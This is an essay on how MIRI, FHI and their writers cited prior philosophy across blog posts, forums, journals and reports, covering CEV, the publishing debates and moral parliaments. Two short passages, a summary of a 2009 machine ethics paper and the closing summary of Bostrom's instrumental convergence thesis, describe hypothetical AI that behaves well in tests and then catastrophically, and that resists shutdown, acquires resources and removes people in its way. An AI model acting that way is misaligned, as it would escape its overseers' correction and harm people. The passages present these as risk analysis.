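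The academic outlet changed what Yudkowsky cited. The share of outside references rose from 15% in the blog post to 78% in the paper, and he cited a philosopher for more than an objection. But although the paper recommends starting from people's values and improving them by reflection, it cites none of the ideal advisor theorists. A six-page paper has no space to review their work, but citing Railton would have added only one line.

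Yudkowsky's ideas hardly changed between his blog posts and the conference paper. When the longer version, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, was posted on LessWrong, the first commenter described it as "Mostly stuff we've heard before", but useful to have in one place.

### A blog post by another author

Luke Muehlhauser posted *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy* on LessWrong in March 2011. He argued that most of the forum's philosophy had been standard for half a century among the followers of W. V. Quine. Quine, a Harvard philosopher, thought that philosophy should be continuous with science and that the study of knowledge belonged to psychology. Yudkowsky had written that he had never heard of a central repository of philosophy of this kind. Muehlhauser answered that there were "hundreds of philosophers who do that".

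Muehlhauser's post ends with seven references, all from outside the two institutes, but they are a poor measure of how he treated prior work. He copied six of them along with a long passage he quotes from the preface to *Rethinking Intuition*, a book on philosophers' reliance on intuitive judgements. The seventh is a talk by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, from which he takes a closing joke. The list contains nothing by Quine, although Quine is the subject of the post and Muehlhauser quotes him twice. His treatment of Quine has to be judged from the text of the post, which sets out what Quine believed about knowledge, free will and the meaning of words, and compares it with what Yudkowsky had written.

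| | *The Meaning of Right* | *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* | Muehlhauser's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet | Blog | Conference proceedings | Forum |
| References, or works named | 13 | 9 | 7 |
| Share from outside | 2 of 13 (15%) | 7 of 9 (78%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| Names the nearest precedent | No | No | Yes |
| Engages with it | No | No | In part |

Muehlhauser describes Quine's views without testing them, so he engages with them only in part. Still, he named his nearest precedent even though he was writing on a forum with no referees, while Yudkowsky did not name his at a conference. This comparison favors Muehlhauser because precedents were his topic. A fairer example is his post on statistical prediction rules, simple formulas that often predict better than experts. He told readers that most of it came from *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, a 2004 book by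 the philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout.

### The argument in the comments

Yudkowsky disputed the post at length in the comments. He wrote that he had "invented the relevant positions myself" when his theory of friendly AI needed them, and had then used Google to find the nearest equivalents in philosophy. He gave the interview in which he called his view "moral functionalism" only after such a search, and he had not explored that part of the field until he wanted to use philosophers' terms. This means he left Jackson out of the 2008 post because he had not read him, which the post itself does not make clear.

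An author has an interest in appearing original, so this testimony needs support, and the same thread contains some. Yudkowsky credits the philosopher C. S. Peirce with the idea that beliefs should "pay rent" in predictions, the logician Alfred Tarski with his theory of truth, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl with his understanding of causes. He doesn't seem to have hidden the influences he knew about, but he may have had others he didn't recognize. One commenter argued that people absorb philosophers' ideas from the general culture and take them for common sense. Another, who taught ethics, said the same of people who believe they reached their moral views unaided but are really combining Kant and Bentham.

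Yudkowsky's defence of his method deserves fairer consideration than his tone encouraged. He wrote that some wheels are "cheaper to reinvent than to look up and then modify". He wanted ideas that he could build into a machine, while the philosophers had worked from different premises and for other purposes, so he would have to find, understand and rebuild one of their theories before he could use it. If the idea is simple, he can save time by working it out himself and looking for similar work later.

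Yudkowsky also thought that agreement with philosophers on basic points was worth little. Like Quine's followers, he denied that people have a free will exempt from physical causes, but he compared this point to grade-school arithmetic. He thought the difficult part was to describe the brain process that makes people feel they have such a freedom, in enough detail that somebody could program it. He challenged Muehlhauser to name one question that philosophers had explained in this way, and asked him not to link to a book on Amazon where he would look at ten random pages and give up. He believed that philosophers as a profession couldn't tell their good work from their bad, and that beginners who read them would learn to argue about problems instead of solving them.

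Muehlhauser replied with a list of useful contributions from philosophy, which had 22 entries after he struck out predicate logic. Yudkowsky went through the first 13 in order. He had already credited some, such as Dennett's work on people who believe that they ought to believe something. He said others were the work of mathematicians or AI researchers, were obvious to any programmer, or were no help in building an AI. He stopped just before reflective equilibrium, which Muehlhauser had described as central to CEV and therefore as philosophy that Yudkowsky was already using.

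Yudkowsky's claims about philosophy were not always accurate. He believed that most philosophers before Pearl had dismissed causation as an illusion produced by correlation. A commenter pointed out that David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker had originated the counterfactual approach, which asks what would have happened otherwise, and that Pearl cites them. Yudkowsky conceded at once. He was more reliable on psychology. He recognised the statistical prediction rules from Robyn Dawes's chapter in a well-known collection on human judgement, which he cited from memory, whereas Muehlhauser had come to the original research through the philosophers.

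Yudkowsky had no academic training in psychology or philosophy, yet he read and cited psychology, so a lack of training can't explain why he neglected the philosophers. He told his readers to study mathematics, physics, cognitive science and mainstream AI, so he didn't distrust all academic work. But he did distrust philosophy, and thought it reasonable to "simply ignore the field". This would have kept him away from Jackson whether he was writing a post or a chapter.

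Yudkowsky's argument about effort holds for philosophical positions but not for the objections to them. An intelligent person can work out in an evening that we might defer to what better-informed versions of ourselves would want, but it took many philosophers several decades to find out what is wrong with the idea. When Yudkowsky wrote his essay on CEV, Sobel's problem of comparing lives was already in print, and Yudkowsky later admitted he had not solved it. Reading the philosophers would have shown him from the start where the difficulty lay, though it would not have given him a theory ready to program.

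Looking things up also took less effort than Yudkowsky supposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics*, a free article that was online by the summer of 2007, opens by asking whether there are moral facts and how they might relate to facts about psychology and happiness. Yudkowsky was asking the same questions a year later. The later search he described does not seem to have gone much further than finding the right labels. He wrote that the philosophers' versions were "never quite exactly right", but he did not say which versions he had read or what was wrong with them. A reader asked him for these details, and in particular what he found inadequate in Jackson and Pettit.

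Muehlhauser accepted Yudkowsky's account of how he had reached his views. He agreed that reinventing the wheel is sometimes easier, but added that sometimes it isn't. The nearest precedent can be hard to find, even for Muehlhauser, who knew far more philosophy than most people on the forum and was looking for work that MIRI could use. None of the 22 entries on his list is an ideal advisor theory, though he was recommending these theories by November.

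The two men also disagreed about what academic papers are good for. One entry on the list was a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers on the *intelligence explosion*, the idea that a machine able to design better machines would set off a rapid rise in machine intelligence. Muehlhauser thought that Chalmers had made the case in a more organised way than anyone at MIRI. Yudkowsky objected that Chalmers's scheme had no place for most of the issues that he and Hanson had debated on Overcoming Bias, and took this as a sign of how much authors must simplify to get published. Muehlhauser granted that the debate went further, but it was scattered over hundreds of posts, mostly without references, and a newcomer could learn the main arguments much faster from Chalmers. An author with Yudkowsky's view of journals had little reason to write for them, as the selection explanation predicts.

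### What isolation produces

One commenter defended working apart from other philosophers on grounds other than saving time. He wrote that philosophy sometimes advances when people work out the consequences of their assumptions in relative isolation instead of arguing about the assumptions. They usually make mistakes and repeat what others have done, but they also have new ideas, and he thought that "[p]remature engagement can minimize all three."

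Yudkowsky's posts fit this description fairly well. The mistakes and repetitions are easy to find. The new ideas include his account of "should" as the backward half of a planning procedure. This is a specific proposal about how the brain works, and Jackson and Pettit had not offered one. Someone who began with their books might have spent the summer of 2008 on the meaning of moral terms and never thought about planning programs. Nobody can say how often early reading prevents new ideas, since there is no record of the ideas it prevents.

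However, the commenter objected only to *premature* engagement, and advised putting off reading the philosophers. A researcher could draft a theory alone, then look for its rivals and answer them before publishing, without losing any of the new ideas. Seven years after the essay on CEV, Yudkowsky was still defending his decision to leave the philosophers aside.

### A colleague's testimony

In 2012 Muehlhauser, who by then ran MIRI, replied to a LessWrong user who had argued that the institute should give up academic papers and just write well-organised blog posts with citations. Muehlhauser said this might take much more effort than the user thought. He said that Yudkowsky, for example, found such work very difficult, which was why his papers, such as the essay on CEV, "still read like long blog posts" and cited so little.

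Muehlhauser worked with Yudkowsky and could see how he wrote. Another reason to believe him is that he was publicly admitting a weakness of MIRI's founder, in a discussion about how to make the institute look more credible. But he was also arguing for more papers, and elsewhere in the discussion he used his own chapter with Helm as an example of how to write them, so he had some motive to exaggerate the contrast. His remark about citations is also too sweeping. It fits the essay on CEV and the conference paper, but not the chapter on cognitive biases, which cites dozens of psychological studies.

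If the remark is about Yudkowsky's writing on values, it supports the visibility explanation, because it describes a habit that persisted across outlets. On the format explanation, he could have acquired the habit by blogging and carried it into his papers. But the essay on CEV already shows the habit and predates Overcoming Bias, although Yudkowsky was by then writing for mailing lists, which had no stricter requirements than blogs.

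Another user responded to Muehlhauser's remark by arguing that if Yudkowsky found scholarly writing so hard, trying to get papers published would be "excellent discipline" for him. The user added that a proper literature review would stop him from reinventing what others had already done. Somebody replied that this was unnecessary because Muehlhauser and his research assistants were already handling it.

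## MIRI's decision to write academic papers, 2011 to 2012

Yudkowsky's treatment of philosophy hardly changed when he moved from a blog to a conference. He may just have been stubborn, so a whole institute is a better test. MIRI had let its researchers publish however they liked, but in 2011 and 2012 it began to want academic papers. If the format explains how researchers treat prior work, MIRI's existing staff should soon have started searching the literature and responding to what they found.

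### Before the change

Some people at MIRI were already responding to outside researchers' work before anybody asked them to. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton presented *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (2009) at a conference on computing and philosophy in Tokyo while they were visiting fellows at the institute. It begins with the proposals then current in machine ethics, such as breeding populations of programs and keeping the most moral ones, modeling moral thinking with neural networks, and making machines follow Kant or the utilitarians.

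The three then identify four assumptions made by machine ethicists that suit near-future robots but would fail for a machine far more intelligent than people. The first is that a machine cannot redesign itself. A superintelligent one could, so it would need goals that it had no wish to rewrite. The second is that people will stay more powerful than machines and can therefore give them reasons to cooperate. A superintelligent machine could impose its wishes by force, so it would have to value the same outcomes as people do, as ends in themselves. The third is that machines can be tested in conditions close to those of real use. But a machine's knowledge and incentives change as it grows more capable, and goals that led to harmless behaviour in the tests might later lead to a catastrophe. The fourth is that machines can be improved step by step under human supervision, which an intelligence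 explosion could make impossible.

For three of the four assumptions, Shulman and colleagues cite someone who made the assumption. This engages with prior work, although each answer is only a sentence long. The three-page paper has 19 references, and 16 of them (84%) come from outside, counting works by Yudkowsky and Bostrom and a talk at MIRI's own Singularity Summit as internal. Yudkowsky's 2011 conference paper is twice as long and has about half as many references.

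They covered prior work less well when making their own recommendation. They conclude that a superintelligent machine needs values that fully reflect humanity's, and they cite research on how little insight people have into their moral intuitions. But they name none of the philosophers who had asked which of a person's wishes should count and how those wishes should first be corrected. Still, MIRI's researchers differed a good deal in how they treated outside work, even when they published in the same kind of outlet and before any change of policy.

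### The case for journals

Luke Muehlhauser posted *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* on LessWrong in early 2011, before he joined the staff. MIRI had accepted him as a visiting fellow, and by November he was running the institute. He wrote that he had read about 80% of the literature on machine ethics and that the field had not caught up with Yudkowsky's thinking of about 2001. He thought MIRI was partly at fault because it had never published in an established peer-reviewed journal, so academics had no reason to know its ideas.

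Muehlhauser was therefore complaining that academics neglected MIRI, not that MIRI neglected them. He gave four reasons for writing journal papers, which fit this complaint. Papers would impress donors, make the institute look less like a cult, save its staff from answering the same basic questions, and bring in clever people who would never read dozens of linked blog posts. None of the reasons was that MIRI might be wrong about something. A reader objected that the main purpose of publishing should be to invite criticism, and Muehlhauser added this as a fifth reason.

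To show how to write such a paper, he imagined himself in 2004, helping Yudkowsky rewrite the essay on CEV for a journal. They would first have cited the two dozen or so works that then existed on giving machines ethical goals. They would have dropped the word "volition", because philosophers already wrote about "informed desires". They would also have had to separate two things that Yudkowsky called extrapolation. One is correcting the means people choose to reach their ends. Fred wants box A only to get the diamond, so telling him where the diamond is corrects his choice of means without changing his end. The other can change the ends themselves, since people might come to want different things for their own sake if they "had grown up farther together".

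A literature search would have improved the essay's substance as well as its terminology. Few people would object to correcting Fred about a box, but having a machine act on ends he does not yet have requires an explanation of why those ends have authority over him. Rosati had raised that question in 1995. According to Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky later agreed that the distinction was useful but said the essay did not go into enough detail to need it.

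Muehlhauser had remarked that an academic who opened the CEV essay would recognise an "idealized preference" theory, see no reply to the usual objections, and stop reading. A reader searched for those keywords and soon reported in the comments that some of his own objections to CEV were standard ones. He had evidently worked them out himself, and could find them in print once he knew the theory's name.

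Yudkowsky read a couple of pages of the Sobel paper that Muehlhauser had linked to, gave up, and concluded that MIRI could probably ignore anything written for other philosophers. He cared about reaching the general public and competent AI researchers. Muehlhauser replied that those researchers read journals too, but he agreed that Sobel's paper was badly written and called not reading it a wise choice. Yudkowsky also said that only he and Carl Shulman could write academic papers at MIRI, and that he was busy with a book.

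### The reasons against

In April 2011 Muehlhauser posted *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, which listed four points others had put to him. The first was that work Yudkowsky and Bostrom had posted on websites seemed to get more attention than journal versions. The second was that journal papers required a lot of time, money and expertise. The third was that referees were biased and journals disfavored novel work. The fourth was that influencing established academics, who had already met all these demands, was easier than meeting the demands oneself. Shulman was already doing this, and the academics usually thanked him in their acknowledgements.

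Muehlhauser declined to elaborate, but a commenter gave an example of the first point. He had just read a dissertation from Rutgers, which has one of the leading philosophy departments, on how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is true. Its author named three inspirations: Mill's *On Liberty*, Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, an essay published on a website rather than in a journal. The dissertation discussed Yudkowsky at the greatest length. This example is not evidence of what MIRI itself reads.

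Another commenter argued that peer review keeps authors honest, because referees check that they aren't misdescribing other positions or "'reviewing' the relevant previous literature in a grossly selective way". Readers who aren't specialists can't check this for themselves. Somebody replied that Grigori Perelman had simply put his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics, online. But Perelman had solved a problem that every specialist knew, with a proof that they could check line by line. Philosophers have much less reason to volunteer to referee an essay on what a machine ought to value.

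One commenter suggested a division of labour in which FHI would write for journals and MIRI would not. MIRI never made this a rule. If it had, referees would have seen its ideas only when someone in Oxford took them up, and the two institutes would have differed even more. The rule would also have produced the pattern the selection explanation predicts, in which people willing to read the literature work at one institute and people unwilling to read it work at the other.

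### The debate of June 2012

By the summer of 2012 Muehlhauser no longer agreed with either of his posts. A LessWrong user now argued that academic papers are a poor place to discuss how to make AI safe. He said that journals take months or years to publish what a forum can discuss within hours, that most people can't get past the paywalls, and that hardly anyone reads the papers. He also thought that referees were strict and unreliable, and that universities reward conformity.

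Muehlhauser granted some of this but defended papers for other reasons. He argued that famous scientists receive more manuscripts than they can read and use peer review to decide which to open. With papers, MIRI also didn't have to explain its ideas to every newcomer in person. Writing a paper "kinda-forced" him to write more clearly than he might otherwise, and to connect his claims to the relevant research. He contrasted this with the unreferenced debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, in which readers could interpret every other paragraph in five ways.

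Muehlhauser's remark about being forced supports the format explanation, because he wrote both posts and papers and was admitting that he would be tempted to do less if nobody required more. But he spoke only of "empirical literatures". Even Yudkowsky cited experiments when he used them, so the gap in MIRI's references was in moral philosophy.

In the same thread, Muehlhauser wrote that almost all of MIRI's research took place outside papers, on mailing lists and forums and in conversation, which limits how much the paper format can explain. The day before, he had talked for three hours with Yudkowsky, the MIRI researcher Anna Salamon and Paul Christiano, a young theorist. He thought they had covered more ground than a 20-page paper could, because they agreed on so much background that nobody had written down. When he listed the purposes of MIRI's papers, he didn't think to include original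 research. Whoever writes the paper afterwards can look up the precedents, but by then the idea has taken shape, and the people who shaped it may never read the objections. At that stage, a journal's rules can improve little beyond the write-up. The 2012 chapter on CEV fits this description, since it added references but left the formula unchanged.

Academics also develop their ideas informally. A commenter with a doctorate in experimental psychology said that researchers in that field discuss new work in talks, at poster sessions and in journal clubs, where students and staff go through recent papers. So informal discussion can't by itself explain why MIRI neglected philosophy. Members of a journal club have at least read the same outside paper, whereas the four people at MIRI relied on their own background.

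Referees also had less power over MIRI than over a university department, because MIRI researchers' careers did not depend on any particular journal. Muehlhauser said that if a journal asked for 30 hours of revisions that MIRI did not think improved the paper, the institute would submit it elsewhere. He had used the helpful comments on his two chapters for the Springer volume and ignored the rest. A referee could have asked for a reply to Sobel, but MIRI might have refused.

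### The research assistants and the bibliography

MIRI handled the effort scholarship required by dividing the work. In 2011 Muehlhauser advised people with brilliant ideas and no taste for research to find a partner who would do the "literature slog", and in the comments he suggested having volunteers download papers from university libraries. By 2012 he had remote research assistants. This was efficient, but an assistant who finds a damaging objection can only cite it or report it, and someone with authority over the theory still has to read it and change his mind.

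Muehlhauser's *AI Risk Bibliography 2012* shows how thorough the search for prior work could be. It lists about 80 works in chronological order, from an 1863 newspaper article in which Samuel Butler imagined machines as humanity's successors to chapters still awaiting publication. It includes the statistician I. J. Good's papers on ultraintelligent machines, and also work by critics, such as a 2008 conference paper arguing that "Friendly AI" would not work. More than a third of the entries are by people who worked at or were associated with one of the two institutes.

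With a few early exceptions, Muehlhauser listed only texts that discussed AI risk at length, and he left out most of machine ethics. This rule excluded the works most relevant to the charge against MIRI, such as those of Railton and Sobel, who did not write about AI. The rule makes sense for a bibliography of a new subject, and Muehlhauser knew the philosophers from other reading. But a new researcher who relied on the list would have learned who had worried about intelligent machines without learning about theories of whose wishes those machines should follow.

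### What MIRI published afterwards

The counts below compare MIRI's publications before and after the change. They follow the dates in the publication list on MIRI's website, which puts the Springer chapters under 2013.

| | 2001–2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Book chapters and conference papers | 12 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Working papers, reports, notes and preprints | 8 | 1 | 2 | 18 |
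| Total | 20 | 3 | 8 | 22 |

The first journal articles appeared in 2012, in line with the new policy. Output nearly tripled in 2013, but all of the growth was in work without outside review, much of it mathematical. Two of that year's 18 unrefereed papers later appeared in journals. The move towards academic outlets also eventually faded, since all seven entries for 2024 and 2025 are preprints or MIRI's own reports.

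In *Three new papers on AI risk* (2012), a LessWrong post, MIRI counted five peer-reviewed publications by its research fellows and associates for all the years up to 2011 and expected eight in 2012 alone. Publishers' delays pushed four of the eight into later years, but four others took their place. The count of five excludes nine conference papers from 2009 and 2010, including the one on machine ethics, perhaps because those conferences reviewed little more than abstracts. The rise in academic work was therefore less sudden than the count suggests.

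Of the two staff members Yudkowsky had thought capable of writing papers, only Shulman contributed to the eight from 2012, and he co-wrote one with Bostrom. Kaj Sotala, whom MIRI hired late that year, wrote or co-wrote three. Research associates, who were not on the staff, wrote the other four. Yudkowsky's contribution to the Springer volume was a shortened version of his 2008 chapter, and his main work of 2013 was a 93-page technical report that MIRI issued itself. The academic papers thus came mostly from recruits and outside co-authors, as the selection explanation predicts. The new policy still mattered, because an institute that wants papers will look for people who can write them, but it did little to change how the existing staff wrote.

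The recruits cited more. In the opening of their chapter for the Springer volume, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) say that others have discussed these questions before, and in a single sentence cite 14 works by ten authors, from Turing to the AI theorist Marcus Hutter. They wanted to write a short review for newcomers. Newcomers could learn from that sentence where to look, but not what the ten authors thought. Shulman and his colleagues had named fewer people in 2009, but had said what some of them assumed and why it would fail.

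In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser told supporters that the institute had published more than 30 research papers. MIRI's list has 31 entries up to that date, so he was probably including the 11 that MIRI or their authors had put online without peer review. In the same sentence he mentioned dozens of original research articles on LessWrong, which shows that MIRI still regarded forum posts as research even though it wanted academic papers.

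Outsiders judged MIRI's output by a stricter standard. In *Tumblr on MIRI*, a 2014 post on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander described a dispute with a critic who had a doctorate in physics. The critic counted six peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations in MIRI's whole existence, which he thought a single graduate student could match. He also complained that the citations to MIRI's work came mostly from MIRI and FHI themselves. Alexander answered that this is normal in a small field, and gave the example of the three or four teams studying a psychiatric questionnaire he was working on, who mostly cite one another. This is a fair defence for papers on the intelligence explosion, which few other people studied, but not for those on moral philosophy, where MIRI could have cited hundreds of specialists.

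### Comments in place of referees

An author's missing references matter less if a forum's readers supply them. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, made the general case for forums in *Online discussion is better than pre-publication peer review* (2017). Defenders of peer review had told him that without it, cranks and people repeating old ideas would overwhelm researchers. He replied that both are easy to spot on a forum. He judged posts in his own speciality himself and relied on votes and comments for the rest. He also argued that because every specialist can see all the work in the field, only one needs to notice something promising and tell the others. Comments are public too, he noted, so careless critics damage their own reputation.

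One academic answered that spotting cranks takes so much effort that he and others had given up. Another commenter said that two anonymous referees, who had a questionnaire to complete, each wrote a couple of pages and found important flaws in his article. He thought they might have ignored it if he had just posted it. Checking a stranger's references attracts little attention, and a third commenter, one of the forum's most highly rated users, admitted that he worked hard on a problem only when other people's attention rewarded him. He also found it very discouraging when a post got no replies.

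Journals that tried public comments had similar experiences. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *The problems with calling comments post publication peer review* (2012), a former member of the journal *Pediatrics* recalls launching online letters there in 1998 under the name "post-publication peer-review". The letters were better than he had expected, and a grocery store clerk sent in a memorable statistical correction, but he came to think of them as letters rather than reviews. Simply Statistics' *Preprints are great, but post publication peer review isn't ready for prime time* (2016) supports review before publication with an experiment it calls contrived, in which the accuracy of solutions rose from 39% to 78% after other people reviewed them. The experiment tested whether reviewers catch wrong answers, which is different from noticing that a paper has missed earlier work.

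Readers only sometimes pointed out missing precedents. One corrected Yudkowsky on the history of causation, but none of the readers whose questions he printed with the CEV essay pointed to an earlier ethical theory. When Muehlhauser posted the bibliography on LessWrong, he asked readers to tell him what he had missed. Nobody named a missing work, though one reader enjoyed a sentence of Butler's about a union between two steam engines and another asked for links to drafts.

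A commenter or referee can supply a reference only if they know it. An editor can choose a referee who works on theories of well-being, while a forum depends on who is reading. Wei Dai's argument is strongest for subjects that the forum's members know well, such as AI risk, and weak for moral philosophy, because readers who had learned to ignore that field were unlikely to notice missing references to it.

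### The same argument in 2023

The dispute returned in 2023, when the machine learning researcher David Krueger urged AI safety researchers outside universities to write up their results for academic venues. They had told him that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. He answered that they were missing people they did not know, and half-seriously proposed that funders pay only for work outsiders could read. He also said, in a remark he called cynical, that unpublished research protects its authors from more skilled competitors.

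Krueger's critics did not accept that they were avoiding competition. One thought that preparing work for machine learning conferences might cut some people's research by half or more, by steering them towards problems that referees liked. This critic studied the brain without publishing in journals, and believed that his blog posts and conversations had reached far more neuroscientists than papers would have. A former neuroscientist called the wait for peer review an "insane slowdown". Even a supporter of Krueger's proposal, who wanted safety researchers to compare their results with earlier work, conceded that the machine learning community was bad at this. Moving to its conferences might therefore do little to improve how safety researchers treated prior work.

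The reply most relevant to the neglect of prior work came from someone who wrote for both journals and forums. He argued that it is easy to believe you are making progress when referees would quickly reject the work as a duplicate of something you have never heard of. He also worried that people who have never published a reviewed paper do not learn the necessary skills. On this view, journals matter mainly because they train authors to search the literature, a habit they carry over to blog posts and would not otherwise develop.

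The histories of MIRI's two main writers don't support this idea, although it would reconcile the format explanation with the fact that authors carry their habits from one outlet to another. Muehlhauser read academic philosophy long before he wrote a paper, and said in 2011 that he had never published in a philosophy journal. Yudkowsky wrote a well-referenced chapter for a reviewed volume in 2006, but two years later he published *The Meaning of Right* without looking for its precedents.

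## Nick Bostrom's blog posts, web preprints and journal papers

Nick Bostrom had the academic training that most of MIRI's writers lacked, and he also wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias. If academic training makes people look up prior work wherever they write, his posts should cite more of it than Yudkowsky's. If citation depends on the outlet instead, his posts should cite as little as anyone's, and his papers should cite much more.

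### The posts on bias

Bostrom first posted the day after the blog opened, but he was never a frequent contributor. LessWrong's wiki page *Overcoming Bias* lists 48 posts from the first 25 days, and only two are his. In one, *What exactly is bias?* (2006), he rejects Hanson's definition of bias as avoidable systematic error. He objects that under this definition Socrates was biased merely because he had never heard of evolution, while a woman who overrates herself and can't stop doing so is not biased at all. Bostrom suggests that a bias is a non-rational influence that pushes someone's beliefs about a subject in one direction. It may even make the beliefs more accurate, as when a vain person happens to be talented.

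Bostrom's argument reflects his training as a philosopher, since philosophers learn to test definitions with counterexamples like these, but he gives no references. A commenter supplied one, a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese* on how lazy and ignorant a thinker can reasonably be.

In a later post, *Towards a typology of bias*, Bostrom sorted biases by their source. Some come from the social purpose a belief serves, such as impressing other people, some from flaws in the mind, and some from avoidable ignorance. He uses the phrase "fast-and-frugal heuristics" without naming Gerd Gigerenzer, the psychologist who popularized it, and mentions availability bias without naming Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who first described it. Yudkowsky is the only writer he refers to. A commenter who taught critical thinking liked the idea and pointed out that psychologists have "whole libraries"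 on what causes biases.

Yudkowsky, who was self-taught, had cited dozens of works from those libraries in his 2006 chapter, and he cited one of them again on the same blog. He cited more on this subject than Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, did. Bostrom had been writing papers with references for at least eight years by then, so he evidently didn't think a blog post needed them.

### A parliament of moral theories

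Bostrom's most influential post, *Moral uncertainty* (2009), was about what to do if you don't know which moral theory is true. Bostrom imagines someone torn between two kinds of utilitarianism, one that counts total happiness and one that counts average happiness. Creating a new person who is happy, but less happy than everyone else, might add 5 units to the total and take 2 from the average. The person can't simply weigh the 5 against the 2, because there is no given rate for converting units of one into units of the other.

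Bostrom answers by imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to its probability. If someone gives 90% to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism, 90 egoist delegates face 10 utilitarians. With 20 matters to settle by majority rule, the egoists would win every vote and never need to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a lottery will settle each matter, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. The utilitarians care most about whether to give money to research on human extinction, so they offer the egoists their votes on the other 19 matters in return for support on that one. The egoists gain 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 expected victories and give up 0.9, so they accept. The parliament then holds no lottery and does whatever got the most votes, so the person donates part of their income and otherwise lives selfishly.

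The post has no references. Bostrom writes that he and his colleague Toby Ord have arguments against a few possible "solutions", but he doesn't say what the solutions are or who proposed them. He seems to have known of rival views and left them out. Yudkowsky, by contrast, didn't mention Jackson in his post on rightness because he hadn't read Jackson's work.

There was less prior work to leave out than in the case of CEV. Edward Gracely had argued in 1996 that the judgments of different moral theories can't be compared, which is the difficulty in Bostrom's example of the 5 and the 2. Ted Lockhart had published a book, *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, in 2000. But neither had proposed a parliament. Bostrom called his parliament a metaphor that was not exactly correct, and asked readers for improvements. He also announced a paper with Ord. A paper appeared twelve years later, but Bostrom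 was not one of its authors.

### The same idea in a technical report

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021), an FHI technical report, credits the approach to Bostrom and tests it on the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She likes them in that order. She gives 40% credence to the view that only human welfare matters, 30% to the view that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10% to the view that all animals count, including clams, and 20% to a flat prohibition on pork.

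The simplest rule is to follow the most likely theory. Under this rule, Kira should eat the pie, although she is 60% sure that this is wrong. Another rule is to choose the option most likely to be permissible, which is the linguine, at 30% + 20% = 50%. A third rule, *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, also takes into account how much is at stake under each theory. Under this rule, Kira should probably choose the curry, because she would give up only a little pleasure and no animal would die. Newberry and Ord think that her parliament would also choose the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it.

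They explain what is wrong with each rule. Under the rule of following the most probable theory, somebody who is 90% sure of utilitarianism, split evenly between ten versions of it, and gives egoism the other 10% would have to follow egoism, because each version of utilitarianism has only 9%. The rule about permissibility ignores the stakes. Expected choiceworthiness needs a common scale for all theories, and it can let a very improbable theory determine the choice if that theory holds, say, that killing an insect is as bad as killing a person.

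It also tends to miss compromises. Suppose one theory gives option A 10 points and option B 1, a second theory gives them 1 and 10, and both give option C 5. No matter how Kira divides her confidence between the two theories, A or B will average at least 5.5, so she will never choose C, whereas delegates who bargain can settle on it.

Newberry and Ord also acknowledge that their own proposal can give inconsistent results. If three equally likely theories rank three options in a circle, two-thirds of the delegates will prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. A single session covering every decision a person will ever face would avoid such inconsistencies, but nobody could work out the result. They cite Nick Beckstead's argument that any rule must have this defect, be too reckless, or be too timid.

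This is much better than the blog post, and better than Muehlhauser and Helm's treatment of the critics of ideal advisor theories in a refereed volume. Newberry and Ord engaged with other people's work even though their paper had no referees. The scholarly format may have prompted them, but Ord had also just co-written a book on moral uncertainty, and the field had grown. Only five of the works they list on the subject existed when Bostrom wrote his post, and two of those date from before 1700.

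The work most similar to Newberry and Ord's is an earlier preprint by Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, which analysed the parliament with the mathematical theory of bargaining. In September 2019 someone linked to it in *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, a thread on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. Newberry and Ord include the preprint in their reference list but never mention it in the text, and they write of the parliament that "it hasn't been set down in a formal context until now". They can hardly have forgotten Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, because they thank Cotton-Barratt for the point about compromises. A book on risk by the philosopher Lara Buchak is also in the list but not in the text, so perhaps they cut a passage that discussed both works.

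Newberry and Ord never mention Lockhart's book, although they describe one of its proposals, that every theory's best option should count as equally good and every theory's worst option as equally bad. A referee who worked on moral uncertainty would probably have noticed both omissions, and might also have asked what the 40 delegates for human welfare get in exchange for accepting the curry, the dinner they like least. Delegates can trade votes across decisions, so these 40 would have to gain something in another decision, but Newberry and Ord don't say which.

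A more serious objection came later from outside academic publishing. Newberry and Ord see an advantage in the imagined lottery because it gives every party a reason to bargain with even small minorities. Two years later, Yudkowsky gave up the idea of bargaining under the threat of a random dictator because Thomas Cederborg had shown how a small group could use it for extortion. Newberry and Ord distinguish their procedure from a random dictator because their delegates negotiate first, but in Cederborg's example the small group exploits the negotiation.

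Greaves and Cotton-Barratt published *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024) in a journal fifteen years after Bostrom's blog post, and they name him in the first sentence of their abstract. Two academic philosophers thus treated a post with no references as a precedent they had to acknowledge. Forum readers had already examined their preprint. In the 2019 thread, Wei Dai complained that it didn't deal with a problem he had raised on LessWrong. He said he had found nothing about the problem in two doctoral theses on moral uncertainty and had asked Ord. Few of the blog posts or comments in this history followed such a thorough search.

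### *The Superintelligent Will*

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends two claims about very intelligent machines. The *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine's only goal might be to calculate the digits of pi. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that machines with very different final goals would still pursue many of the same intermediate goals. The machine that calculates pi has a reason to keep running, preserve its goal and acquire more computers, and it might remove people who got in its way.

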